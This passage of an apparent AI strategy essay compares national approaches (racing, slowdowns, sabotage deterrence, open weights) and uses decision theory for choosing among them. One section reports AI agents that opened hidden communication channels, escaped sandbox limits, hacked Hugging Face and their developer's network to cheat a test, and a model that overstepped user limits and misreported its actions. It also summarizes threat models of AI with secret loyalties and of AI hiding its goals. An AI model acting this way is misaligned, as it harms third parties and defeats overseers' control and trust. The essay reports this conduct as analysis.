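Even a real monopoly may not be enough to force rivals to accept terms. The research group Convergence Analysis recounts that after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell suggested the United States use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm or join a close military alliance. He thought one or two wars might be necessary but would be brief. Albert Einstein replied that no military leader thought the United States could force a Russian surrender without heavy losses in a ground invasion of Europe and Asia. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The episode shows how easily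 people can overrate an advantage, but it doesn't show how rivals would have responded to Russell's plan, because the United States never tried it.

The error should become clear within a year or two, as rivals keep pace with each new model. The project can then drop its plan, but it will struggle to prove that it has done so, because it will still have the AI and the staff. In the discussion of Critch's second post, the defender of pivotal acts argues that projects should think about such acts long in advance, since rushing into one at the last minute would be more dangerous. That is a good reason to study pivotal acts openly, which should alarm rivals less than secretly building the means to carry them out.

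### Racing when rivals can copy

Countries and companies race to reach powerful AI first and keep the advantage. If rivals can copy each breakthrough, racing mostly brings the danger forward for everyone. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the present pace, and copying lets rivals stay six months behind the leader. If the leader doubles its pace, it gets there in 12 months and its rivals in 18, instead of 24 and 30. The lead is still six months, but everyone has a year less to prepare.

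oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian institute for international affairs, calls the pattern in which open models catch up within months a "rubber-band dynamic". It sees this as the main way that smaller states keep access to the most advanced AI. What frustrates the racer is therefore useful to many other countries, which have little reason to help stop it.

When several developers reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, all of them have to make it safe. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three succeed is about 51 percent.

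Winning the race may not secure a lasting advantage. RAND argues that in plausible intermediate scenarios, the losers could pull ahead later if they were even modestly better at managing risk and recovering from AI-caused disruption. A racer that neglects these abilities for speed may let its rivals overtake it.

The leader will probably discover its mistake within months, when competitors match its new models. Even if it slows down again, they will keep what they learned. The race may also be harder to leave by then. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer.

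### Hardening data centers under a threat of sabotage

A government might fortify its data centers against theft or wartime attack, assuming that rivals will see this as defensive. But if those rivals depend on being able to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, fortification removes their protection.

Jervis distinguishes between shielding cities and hardening missile sites in nuclear deterrence. A shield over a city is offensive because it makes a first strike easier by protecting the attacker from retaliation, which is why the superpowers limited missile defenses. Hardening a missile site is purely defensive because it protects the ability to retaliate without making a first strike easier.

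Under MAIM, a data center is more like a city than a missile site in nuclear deterrence, because its vulnerability restrains its owner. Suppose the owner gives up a dangerous project only if its rival has at least a 67 percent chance of stopping it, while the rival gains from attacking whenever its chance is above 50 percent. Before the owner starts hardening the data center, the rival's chance is 70 percent, so the owner holds back. Halfway through, the chance is 60 percent, which no longer deters the owner but still makes an attack worthwhile. Once the hardening is finished, the chance will be 40 percent, too low to justify an attack. The rival therefore has the most reason to attack while the hardening is under way, even if the owner never intended to race.

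The owner may learn of the problem as soon as rivals notice the construction. It can stop building or invite inspectors at any time before an attack.

Frelinger and Mueller base their plan for a more resilient AI ecosystem partly on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Their plan, like Mazarr's similar advice, suits a gradual takeoff better than a sudden one.

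### Spreading AI when attack is easier

Making powerful AI widely available to strengthen defenders backfires in any field where one attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent. Suppose each group able to make a deadly pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year is 1 percent with ten such groups and 63 percent with 1,000.

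The mistake could go unnoticed for years. With 100 groups, the chance of a release would be almost 10 percent a year, but the chance of going five years without one would still be 61 percent. Supporters of wide access could reasonably take those five years as evidence that they were right. Convergence Analysis also warns that people can't always tell in advance whether a new technology will mainly help attackers or defenders.

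A company that provides a model through its own servers can cut off access when it discovers a danger. Nobody can recall open weights, so after an open release the only remedies are to control the other things an attacker needs and to improve defenses.

### Slowing alone with a small lead

A careful developer might slow down to make its AI safer, assuming that its lead will last or that others will slow down too. If it is seven weeks ahead and pauses for three months, a less careful competitor will probably overtake it. The careful developer may then have less influence over how the most powerful AI is used, and it may cut corners to catch up.

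The defender of pivotal acts argues that a step can make a project less likely to cause a disaster without making a disaster less likely overall. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Extra procedures at the most careful AI project could likewise stop it from acting in time. This objection applies to slowing that project while it builds and deploys AGI. The defender does favor non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field now.

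Whether falling behind is disastrous depends on what a rival could do with its lead. Jervis describes a similar question in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A developer can more safely slow down alone if takeoff is slow and defense is strong, because a competitor can't do much with a lead of a few months.

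The developer will usually notice within weeks or months that it has lost its lead, though a competitor could hide its best model for longer. The developer can then resume work and keep the results of its safety research, so slowing down alone is a fairly easy mistake to correct unless the competitor has already gained a decisive advantage or lost control of its AI. Slowing down together avoids the risk of being overtaken, but a failed agreement can leave a large stock of unused chips.

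### How the mistakes compare

| Strategy | Conditions that suit it | Conditions in which it does harm | When the error shows | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing a decisive act | Fast takeoff, large lead, controllable AI | Slow takeoff, so rivals have time to respond | Within a year or two | Partly; rivals may not believe the plan is over |
| Racing | Breakthroughs are hard to copy or steal | Rivals can copy quickly, so everyone reaches the danger sooner | Within months | The racer can slow down, but rivals keep what they learned |
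| Hardening data centers | Gradual takeoff, with no single project able to overpower the rest | Rivals rely on sabotage to prevent domination | Often during construction | Yes, until someone attacks |
| Spreading AI widely | Defenders can use it at least as well as attackers | Attack is easier and one success can be catastrophic | Possibly not until a catastrophe | No for open weights; yes for access through a company's servers |
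| Slowing alone | The lead outlasts the delay, or falling behind is survivable | Small lead, and a careless rival could do great harm with its own | Within weeks or months | Usually, unless the rival has already acted |

Spreading AI through open weights is the hardest of these mistakes to correct.

### Strategies that defeat one another

A strategy can also fail even under suitable conditions because others are following a different one. Convergence Analysis discusses this in terms of "theories of victory", each of which describes a world where the existential risk from AI stays negligible and a plausible way to get there.

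Work toward one AI strategy can undermine another. An indefinite moratorium requires tight control of computing power, whereas an "AI leviathan" requires someone to build extremely powerful AI. The leviathan would be a single controlled AI or AI-enhanced agency with the power to prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. If one company starts building it, other developers have more reason to reject a moratorium. If another company pursues defensive acceleration by releasing open models to help defenders, a later moratorium would have to cover more people.

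The conflict can arise even when everyone wants stability. Suppose the United States follows Frelinger and Mueller's advice and protects its AI industry, while China expects the threat of sabotage to prevent American domination. Each government thinks its policy makes war less likely, but American protection weakens China's threat and could provoke the attack that both wanted to avoid.

Convergence Analysis wants people in AI governance to state their theories of victory openly where appropriate. If none is clearly best, it prefers measures that support several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening AI governance organizations. Supporters of a moratorium or better defenses can easily be open, since they need other people's help. Someone planning to impose a leviathan has reason to keep quiet, so people are least likely to learn about the plans that would alarm them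 most.

### Races and cooperation in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that shows how such strategies can conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They compete to build radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

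Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others will do, and a facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

Racing often went badly. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the goal on the same turn, and each then rolled separately for the safety of its AI. A single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

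Cooperation was difficult even when players understood the danger. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one important team cheated. No team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Pausing earlier, before anyone had built AGI, often led to better results. Teams had the best chance of success when they recognized the problem early, built trust over years and then agreed on rigorous verification.

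The experience made the facilitators much more worried about war. They came to think it was critical to reach an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments, because a state that expects to lose its independence has reason to attack. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if Western countries kept their autonomy.

The games are useful for finding ways a plan could go wrong, but they can't show how likely each failure is. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they shared lessons with one another along the way. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI, and many Western players were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones.

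Some results also follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and in games with a treaty the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to cheat. The players' refusal to delay deployment is stronger evidence, because the rules allowed a delay and many players knew about AI risk. But players were trying to win a game and risked nothing real by going ahead.

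Expecting the game to end may also encourage cheating. Jervis explains that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier when the players expect to meet again, since each can respond to the other's betrayal. Players on the last turn don't face that threat. Governments normally expect to keep dealing with each other, but they might behave like players on the last turn if they believed that the first country to build superintelligence could permanently overpower the rest.

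## Variables that the three-way map leaves out

Two situations can have the same lead, takeoff speed and offense-defense balance and still need different strategies. To find out what else matters, one can hold those three values fixed in each of the eight combinations, change one other variable, and see whether the recommendation changes. It counts as changed if a recommended strategy stops working or a clearly better one becomes available. A variable that never changes the recommendation can stay off the map.

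### Whether anyone can control the AI

The eight combinations assume that people could learn to control superintelligence with about a year of extra work. If it takes 30 years instead, a national lead runs out long before the work is finished. A project trying to shut down its rivals has no AI it can rely on, and defenders who prepared for criminals face a superintelligence that nobody controls. The recommendation changes in five of the eight combinations. In all five, only a halt could still help, if there is time to arrange one. Martin and colleagues made alignment difficulty an axis of their chart for similar reasons.

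Events at OpenAI in 2026 show that a company can have very capable AI without being able to use it safely. In July, the company was testing how well several models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with weaker safeguards than released products have. Its agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but during training in May, agents had already found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. One team noticed some of this activity late that month. The leaders who responded to a security problem on the same server in early July didn't know its significance. They had the server rebuilt, which wiped the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

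From July 11 to 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but the group continued. Over the following days, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on July 19.

The agents gained nothing by this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but expected the grader to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

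OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October but shelved in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In some tests, it also did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

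A lead in AI is usable only if the developer can rely on the AI to follow instructions and report honestly. An AI that shuts down rival projects has to act against exactly the right targets and stop when told to. If it exceeds its authorization, it could start a war nobody ordered. An AI that does safety research has to report its results honestly, or the researchers may trust a method that doesn't work.

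Suppose the leader's newest AI is six months ahead of its rival's, but the leader needs eight months to bring each new model under control. Then the best AI the leader can safely use is two months behind its rival's newest. If the rival is equally careful and slow, the leader keeps its six-month advantage. A careless rival can't control its newest AI either, but by using it anyway, it can cause the disaster the leader is waiting to prevent.

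None of this shows that superintelligence will be impossible to control. The July agents had reduced safeguards and a task that required breaking into software, and they were trying to pass a test, not to take power. They also interfered with one another's work. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its own tests could catch a problem before release. Detection may also be improving. When an agent got past internet restrictions in September, monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That incident involved another model and was much smaller, so it isn't a direct comparison.

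Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own analysis of the July breach, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In October the two groups reported further weaknesses from a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

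Researchers disagree about how worrying such failures are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Kokotajlo worries more about failures that nobody sees. In an interview on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast, he argues that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realize that they are wrong and hide them until it no longer needs to. If he is right, a year without visible failures would be only weak evidence of good control, even though any visible failure is evidence of poor control.

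### Who holds the lead

A country's lead may in practice belong to a company, a president or a handful of officials. A national lead and unilateral intervention both give someone overwhelming power and depend on that person not abusing it. Both strategies remain possible if a legislature, courts and several independent groups can stop the leading project. But if one person controls the project and nobody can overrule them, a different strategy is needed in the three combinations where the map lists either of these.

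Someone who wants to seize a country today needs many other people to go along. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and enough refusals can end the attempt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to a leader:** a head of government or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only the leader, so nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
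- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI developer builds a hidden allegiance into its systems. Military robots could pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the best AI for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

All three are worse when the lead is large, because nobody outside the project has AI that can expose or resist the plot. A fast takeoff makes exclusive access especially dangerous, since a few months of that access could be worth years of ordinary progress.

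The usual defenses against theft can also help a plotter. Giving fewer people access to a model makes it harder for China to steal, but leaves fewer people who could notice its misuse. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems among several parties. Governments could also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could compromise all of them.

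Nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for the danger of a leader seizing power at home. Kokotajlo points out that a president can't realistically use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence would be effective in domestic politics too. Americans therefore have a reason to want limits on their own country's AI project even if they don't fear China.

A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* objected that a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. This objection is persuasive, and it means that checks on the project's leaders also protect against loss of control. Better control of the AI doesn't remove the danger of a coup, however. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would help with a coup if ordered to, so it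 also needs to refuse some orders.

### How many projects are racing

The size of a lead measures how far behind the nearest rival is, but not how many rivals there are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why the number of rivals matters, a race in which teams can speed up by neglecting safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between zero and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from zero (no precautions) to one (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at one, a disaster at zero and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *μ* is small, safety levels affect who wins more than capability does.

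Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

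The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1. At this level of enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information can make the race more dangerous because teams learn when taking risks would improve their chances of winning. A team that knows it is weak may cut corners on safety to have any chance. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead, although a leader far in front can be careful without losing its lead. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. With five teams, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and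 from 67 to about 45 percent when teams know either only their own capability or everyone's.

One exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Another is that when skill and enmity are both low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

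AI companies today are closest to the last row of the table, because public benchmarks show roughly how their released systems compare. But teams in the model can't make binding agreements, and inspections could help real teams keep one, so the model doesn't show that governments should avoid inspections. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest agreements as a way out of the race. Their result is more worrying for a government that publishes the rankings without limiting anyone's work. The model is also very simple, with one winner and one decision about safety, so its percentages aren't forecasts.

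Adding participants also makes agreements more fragile. Suppose each government has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and one departure ends the agreement. The agreement then has a 67 percent chance of lasting ten years with two governments, but only a 9 percent chance with 12. Five companies in one country are a smaller problem because a single law can bind them all.

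If a dozen countries could build frontier AI on their own, a verified slowdown would become much less promising in three of the eight combinations, all of which involve a slow takeoff. The threat of sabotage would also have to deter all of those countries. The prospects for a national lead would change less, because they depend mainly on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival.

### Whether nuclear forces survive

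The eight combinations make no exception for nuclear deterrence, which could survive even if AI made most other attacks easy.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could add to this by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted communications. But AI could also help a defender deceive an enemy's sensors, for example with decoys and false signals, as Edward Geist stresses in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will soon end the threat of retaliation. Fearon's argument about countermeasures supports their doubt.

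The skeptics have the better case because an attacker has to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 percent each, the chance is still only 90 percent, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The enemy would also have to deal with land-based missiles and bombers, and couldn't rehearse the whole attack.

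This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the submarines would survive or fail independently. A discovery that made the ocean transparent to sensors would expose all ten at once. A cyberattack on the command system might stop all of them from receiving orders, so it matters whether their commanders can retaliate after losing contact with their government. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would make such a discovery, but a leader that relied on it would risk its own cities if it didn't work the first time.

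Whether nuclear forces would survive an attack affects all four combinations with a large lead. If they would survive but attack is easy elsewhere, a leader in a fast takeoff might stop private companies but couldn't safely force a nuclear power to stop, so it would do better to use its lead to bargain. In a slow takeoff, the rival would have less need to threaten sabotage, because falling behind would no longer leave it defenseless.

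If defense is otherwise strong but AI can disarm a nuclear power, a national lead becomes much more dangerous because the rival might threaten to use its weapons before it loses them. With a small lead, nobody gets far enough ahead for this to matter much.

### Time, political will and large computers

A longer wait before takeoff would give governments time to prepare inspections. Inspections would give them a workable option when the lead is small, takeoff is fast and attack is easy, and a better option than unilateral intervention when the lead is large. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave about two years to prepare.

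Governments need political will to carry out a strategy. Without it, no government will negotiate a slowdown, credibly threaten sabotage or make American companies use the national lead for safety. A lack of political will therefore affects five of the eight combinations. The other three rely on a project acting alone, rely on defenders who can update quickly, or have no strategy that works. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something similar a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

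Inspection and sabotage are easier as long as dangerous AI needs large data centers, which hold about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI. If ordinary computers were enough, many more people could join the race, so the recommendation would change in the same three combinations as it would with a dozen capable countries.

### How often each variable changes the answer

The counts below follow from the strategies' premises and are not a published finding. They give all eight combinations equal weight, although some are much more likely than others.

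| Variable | Change tested | Combinations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Control takes decades of work instead of one year | 5 of 8 |
| Political will | Governments won't pay the political cost of acting | 5 of 8 |
| Nuclear survival | Nuclear forces are an exception to the general balance | 4 of 8 |
| Who holds the lead | One person controls the project, with no effective checks | 3 of 8 |
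| Number of capable actors | A dozen countries instead of two | 3 of 8 |
| Dependence on large compute | Ordinary computers are enough | 3 of 8 |
| Time until takeoff | A decade instead of a year or two | 2 of 8 |

Controllability should rank first despite the tie, because a frightening incident could create political will within weeks, but nobody knows how to make superintelligence controllable on demand.

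## Choosing under uncertainty about all three variables

A government has to choose a strategy before it knows how long its lead is, how fast takeoff will be, or whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. It can still choose sensibly by working out how much harm each mistake would do.

### Three rules for choosing

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the usual procedure for choosing under uncertainty. A decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, scores every action in every state, and discards any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several actions usually remain, and no single rule is best for choosing among them.

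The most familiar rule is to minimize expected loss. If L(c, s) is the loss from strategy c in regime s, and p(s) is the probability of that regime, the expected loss of c is

Σ p(s) × L(c, s), summed over all regimes.

Two other rules don't use probabilities. Maximin, which Abraham Wald studied, compares the worst result each strategy could have and chooses the least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret in 1951. The regret of strategy c in regime s is

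L(c, s) − the lowest loss that any strategy has in s.

Regret is how much better someone could have done by knowing the regime in advance. Savage's rule is to choose the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policies derived from 100 different models and finds that accounting for uncertainty about the models favors faster emissions cuts.

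### A worked example

Suppose a government can choose a national lead, a verified slowdown or resilience, and thinks three regimes are possible:

- **Runaway lead:** the lead is large, takeoff is fast and defense is easier than attack.
- **Easy attack:** the lead is small, takeoff is slow and attack is easier.
- **Strong defense:** the lead is small, takeoff is slow and defense is easier.

All the losses below are invented. Zero is the best imaginable result and 100 is a catastrophe. The number in brackets is the regret.

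| Strategy | Runaway lead | Easy attack | Strong defense | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lead | 20 (0) | 90 (60) | 50 (40) | 60 |
| Verified slowdown | 60 (40) | 30 (0) | 30 (20) | 40 |
| Resilience | 70 (50) | 80 (50) | 10 (0) | 50 |

Each strategy is best in one regime, so none can be ruled out at the start. Two advisers who agree on all these losses could still prefer different strategies because they assign different probabilities to the regimes.

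| Probability of runaway lead, easy attack, strong defense | National lead | Verified slowdown | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 43 | 45 | 54 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 55 | 33 | 30 |

A national lead has the lowest expected loss under the probabilities in the top row, and resilience has the lowest under those in the bottom row. If the chance of easy attack stays at 20 percent, resilience is best when the chance of a runaway lead is below 20 percent, a slowdown is best between 20 and 47 percent, and a national lead is best above 47 percent.

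A slowdown is a good compromise, though it is neither adviser's first choice. For any chance of a runaway lead from 10 to 50 percent, its expected loss is at most three points above that of the best option, compared with up to 11 points for resilience and 25 for a national lead. A slowdown also has the lowest maximum regret, at 40.

A slowdown is also the maximin choice, because its worst loss is only 60 points. But suppose the government adds the regime with a small lead, a fast takeoff and easy attack, and that a national lead loses 92 points there while the other strategies lose 95. A national lead then becomes the maximin choice, because it loses 3 points less in a regime where every strategy does badly. Each strategy's greatest regret stays the same, because a 3-point difference is too small to change it. This is a good reason to prefer minimax regret here.

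Minimax regret has a weakness too, because it gives a regime with a one in 1,000 chance as much weight as a likely one. Its result also depends on guesses about losses. If a slowdown lost more than 70 points under a runaway lead, instead of the assumed 60, its greatest regret would exceed 50 and resilience would be the better choice.

The list of regimes matters as well. Dominitz and Manski warn against listing only one state without good evidence, which Manski calls "incredible certitude". Someone who is sure of a fast takeoff makes this mistake. They also warn against listing so many states that credible information goes unused. An example would be treating a three-hour takeoff and a three-year one as equally worth planning for, whatever the evidence.

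### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which starts with a plan instead of a forecast. *Shaping the next one hundred years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) looks for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains the steps. Decision makers define their goals, choices and what they don't know. Analysts use computer models to see how a proposed policy performs in many futures, then look for clusters of futures where it does badly. The decision makers can then change the policy to address those weaknesses.

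Robust decision making has roots in an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions. Robust decision making likewise uses models that nobody trusts as forecasts to find out what could make a plan fail.

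*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application of the method to climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 plausible futures. The combination was better when severe climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely, so people could agree on the policy without agreeing on exact probabilities. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to choosing a mix of munitions. That problem resembles AI strategy in that the answer may be a combination of options.

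In the worked example, a slowdown does worst under a runaway lead, because the takeoff could be over before inspection equipment is ready. The government could build the equipment now. Suppose this adds five points of loss in every regime but makes a slowdown work much better in a fast takeoff, so that the slowdown's losses become 45, 35 and 35. Its greatest regret then falls from 40 to 25.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a difficulty with measuring a plan's robustness by counting the futures in which it succeeds. Analysts use this method because they lack reliable probabilities, but the counting looks a lot like assigning probabilities. If analysts generate 900 futures with a slow takeoff and 100 with a fast one, a plan that fails in every fast takeoff can still succeed in 90 percent of the futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this concern may be answerable. Analysts can reduce the problem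 by reporting the kinds of futures in which a plan fails, as well as how many.

AI strategists have made little use of the method. One proposal is to write an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of AI futures, so policy organizations can test their plans and prepare responses to shocks. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and worried that the organizations might lack the capacity to use the model. The model would have to include guesses about superintelligence that nobody can check, but it could still help find plans that fail under many different guesses.

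The Centre for Future Generations did something similar by hand for its AI scenarios. It chose nine yes-or-no questions, giving 512 combinations, then discarded some and grouped the rest. One discarded combination was powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. The researchers considered it plausible but less relevant to policy than misuse. That is reasonable for warning governments about dangers, but anyone using the remaining scenarios to judge open release would miss the futures in which it goes well.

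### How much to hedge each variable

Hedging against uncertainty about a variable is most valuable when its plausible values require different strategies and a wrong choice can't be undone. By that standard, the eight combinations of lead size, takeoff speed and offense-defense balance show that takeoff speed deserves the most hedging.

A verified slowdown can work in all four combinations with a slow takeoff, so a government that misjudges the lead or the offense-defense balance can still have a workable strategy. No strategy works in more than one of the four combinations with a fast takeoff, so misjudging the lead or the balance is much more dangerous, and the government has less time to correct its mistake. Plausible takeoff lengths also range from hours to years, which is far wider than the plausible range for any measured lead.

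The offense-defense balance comes next, especially in biology, where it is unknown and an open-weight release could be a permanent mistake. Cyber defense needs a smaller hedge, because defenders can often repair software after a mistake.

A country needs to hedge less against misjudging the size of its lead than against misjudging takeoff speed or the offense-defense balance, because independent tests roughly agree on the lead and errors usually show up within months. It still needs to hedge against theft. A country could also measure its lead correctly but misjudge how much it helps. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that systems that excel in controlled conditions often fail against an adversary, so no state can be confident that better AI will bring victory.

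A hedge is still worth buying only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the example, verification equipment reduces the loss from a slowdown by 15 points under a runaway lead and increases it by five points otherwise. A government that has settled on a slowdown and wants the lowest expected loss should buy the equipment only if a runaway lead is more than 25 percent likely. Under minimax regret, it should buy the equipment whatever the probabilities are.

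### What to do before the regime is clear

Real measures differ in how many regimes they suit and how hard they are to reverse.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in most regimes | Securing model weights against thieves; measuring the capability of unreleased models; building verification and the ability to stop | Each takes time, so starting during a fast takeoff may be too late |
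| Keeps an option open | Offering a model through company servers before releasing its weights; keeping talks with rivals going; drafting emergency laws | An option is worthless if nobody uses it in time |
| Commits | Releasing powerful open weights; starting a crash national program; sabotaging a rival; dismantling chip factories | A mistake is slow, costly or impossible to reverse |

Secure weights protect a national lead, keep dangerous AI away from criminals and give defenders more time. They also make it harder to cheat on an agreement by stealing weights. But security strong enough to keep out rival governments would weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. Measurement helps with every strategy, but publishing a ranking of the competitors can intensify a race. A government could get the measurements confidentially and publish only the findings about dangers.

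Verification is most obviously useful for a slowdown, but it also helps with settling a race or deterring one by sabotage, since both depend on seeing what rivals are doing. It helps least with building resilience.

Sullivan and Feldman have a different list of priorities for most of their eight worlds. It includes computing power, advanced manufacturing, research, talent, energy, allies, risk management and the spread of American AI abroad. Risk management overlaps with the measures in the table, and in several worlds they recommend protecting models. But verification and the ability to stop are not among their main priorities.

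The lists differ partly because they serve different goals. Sullivan and Feldman's definition of success includes extending American advantages over China, and more computing power helps with that in nearly every world. It is less clearly useful to someone whose main goal is avoiding loss of control, because it can bring dangerous AI sooner. Decision theory can't settle this disagreement, since it takes the goals as given. But some preparation serves both goals. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national strategy.

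Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a plan ready for each world and to ask whether it could reverse a policy if its forecast changed. Their method therefore supports preparing for verification, even though their list doesn't emphasize it. A government that expects to race could still need inspections if it turned out that both powers feared losing control.

Barnett and Scher argue more directly for preparing to stop. They think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to halt AI development if it decides to. They argue that even people who don't worry about alignment would benefit from this ability, because the monitoring and enforcement needed for a halt would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

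This is a strong argument for building the capacity to halt, because it doesn't depend on wanting a halt now. But an off switch has risks. Whoever controls it could use it to suppress competitors, and governments might refuse inspections because they suspect that preparing for a halt will lead to one. Shared control would reduce the danger of abuse, though it could slow the decision to stop.

### When to change course

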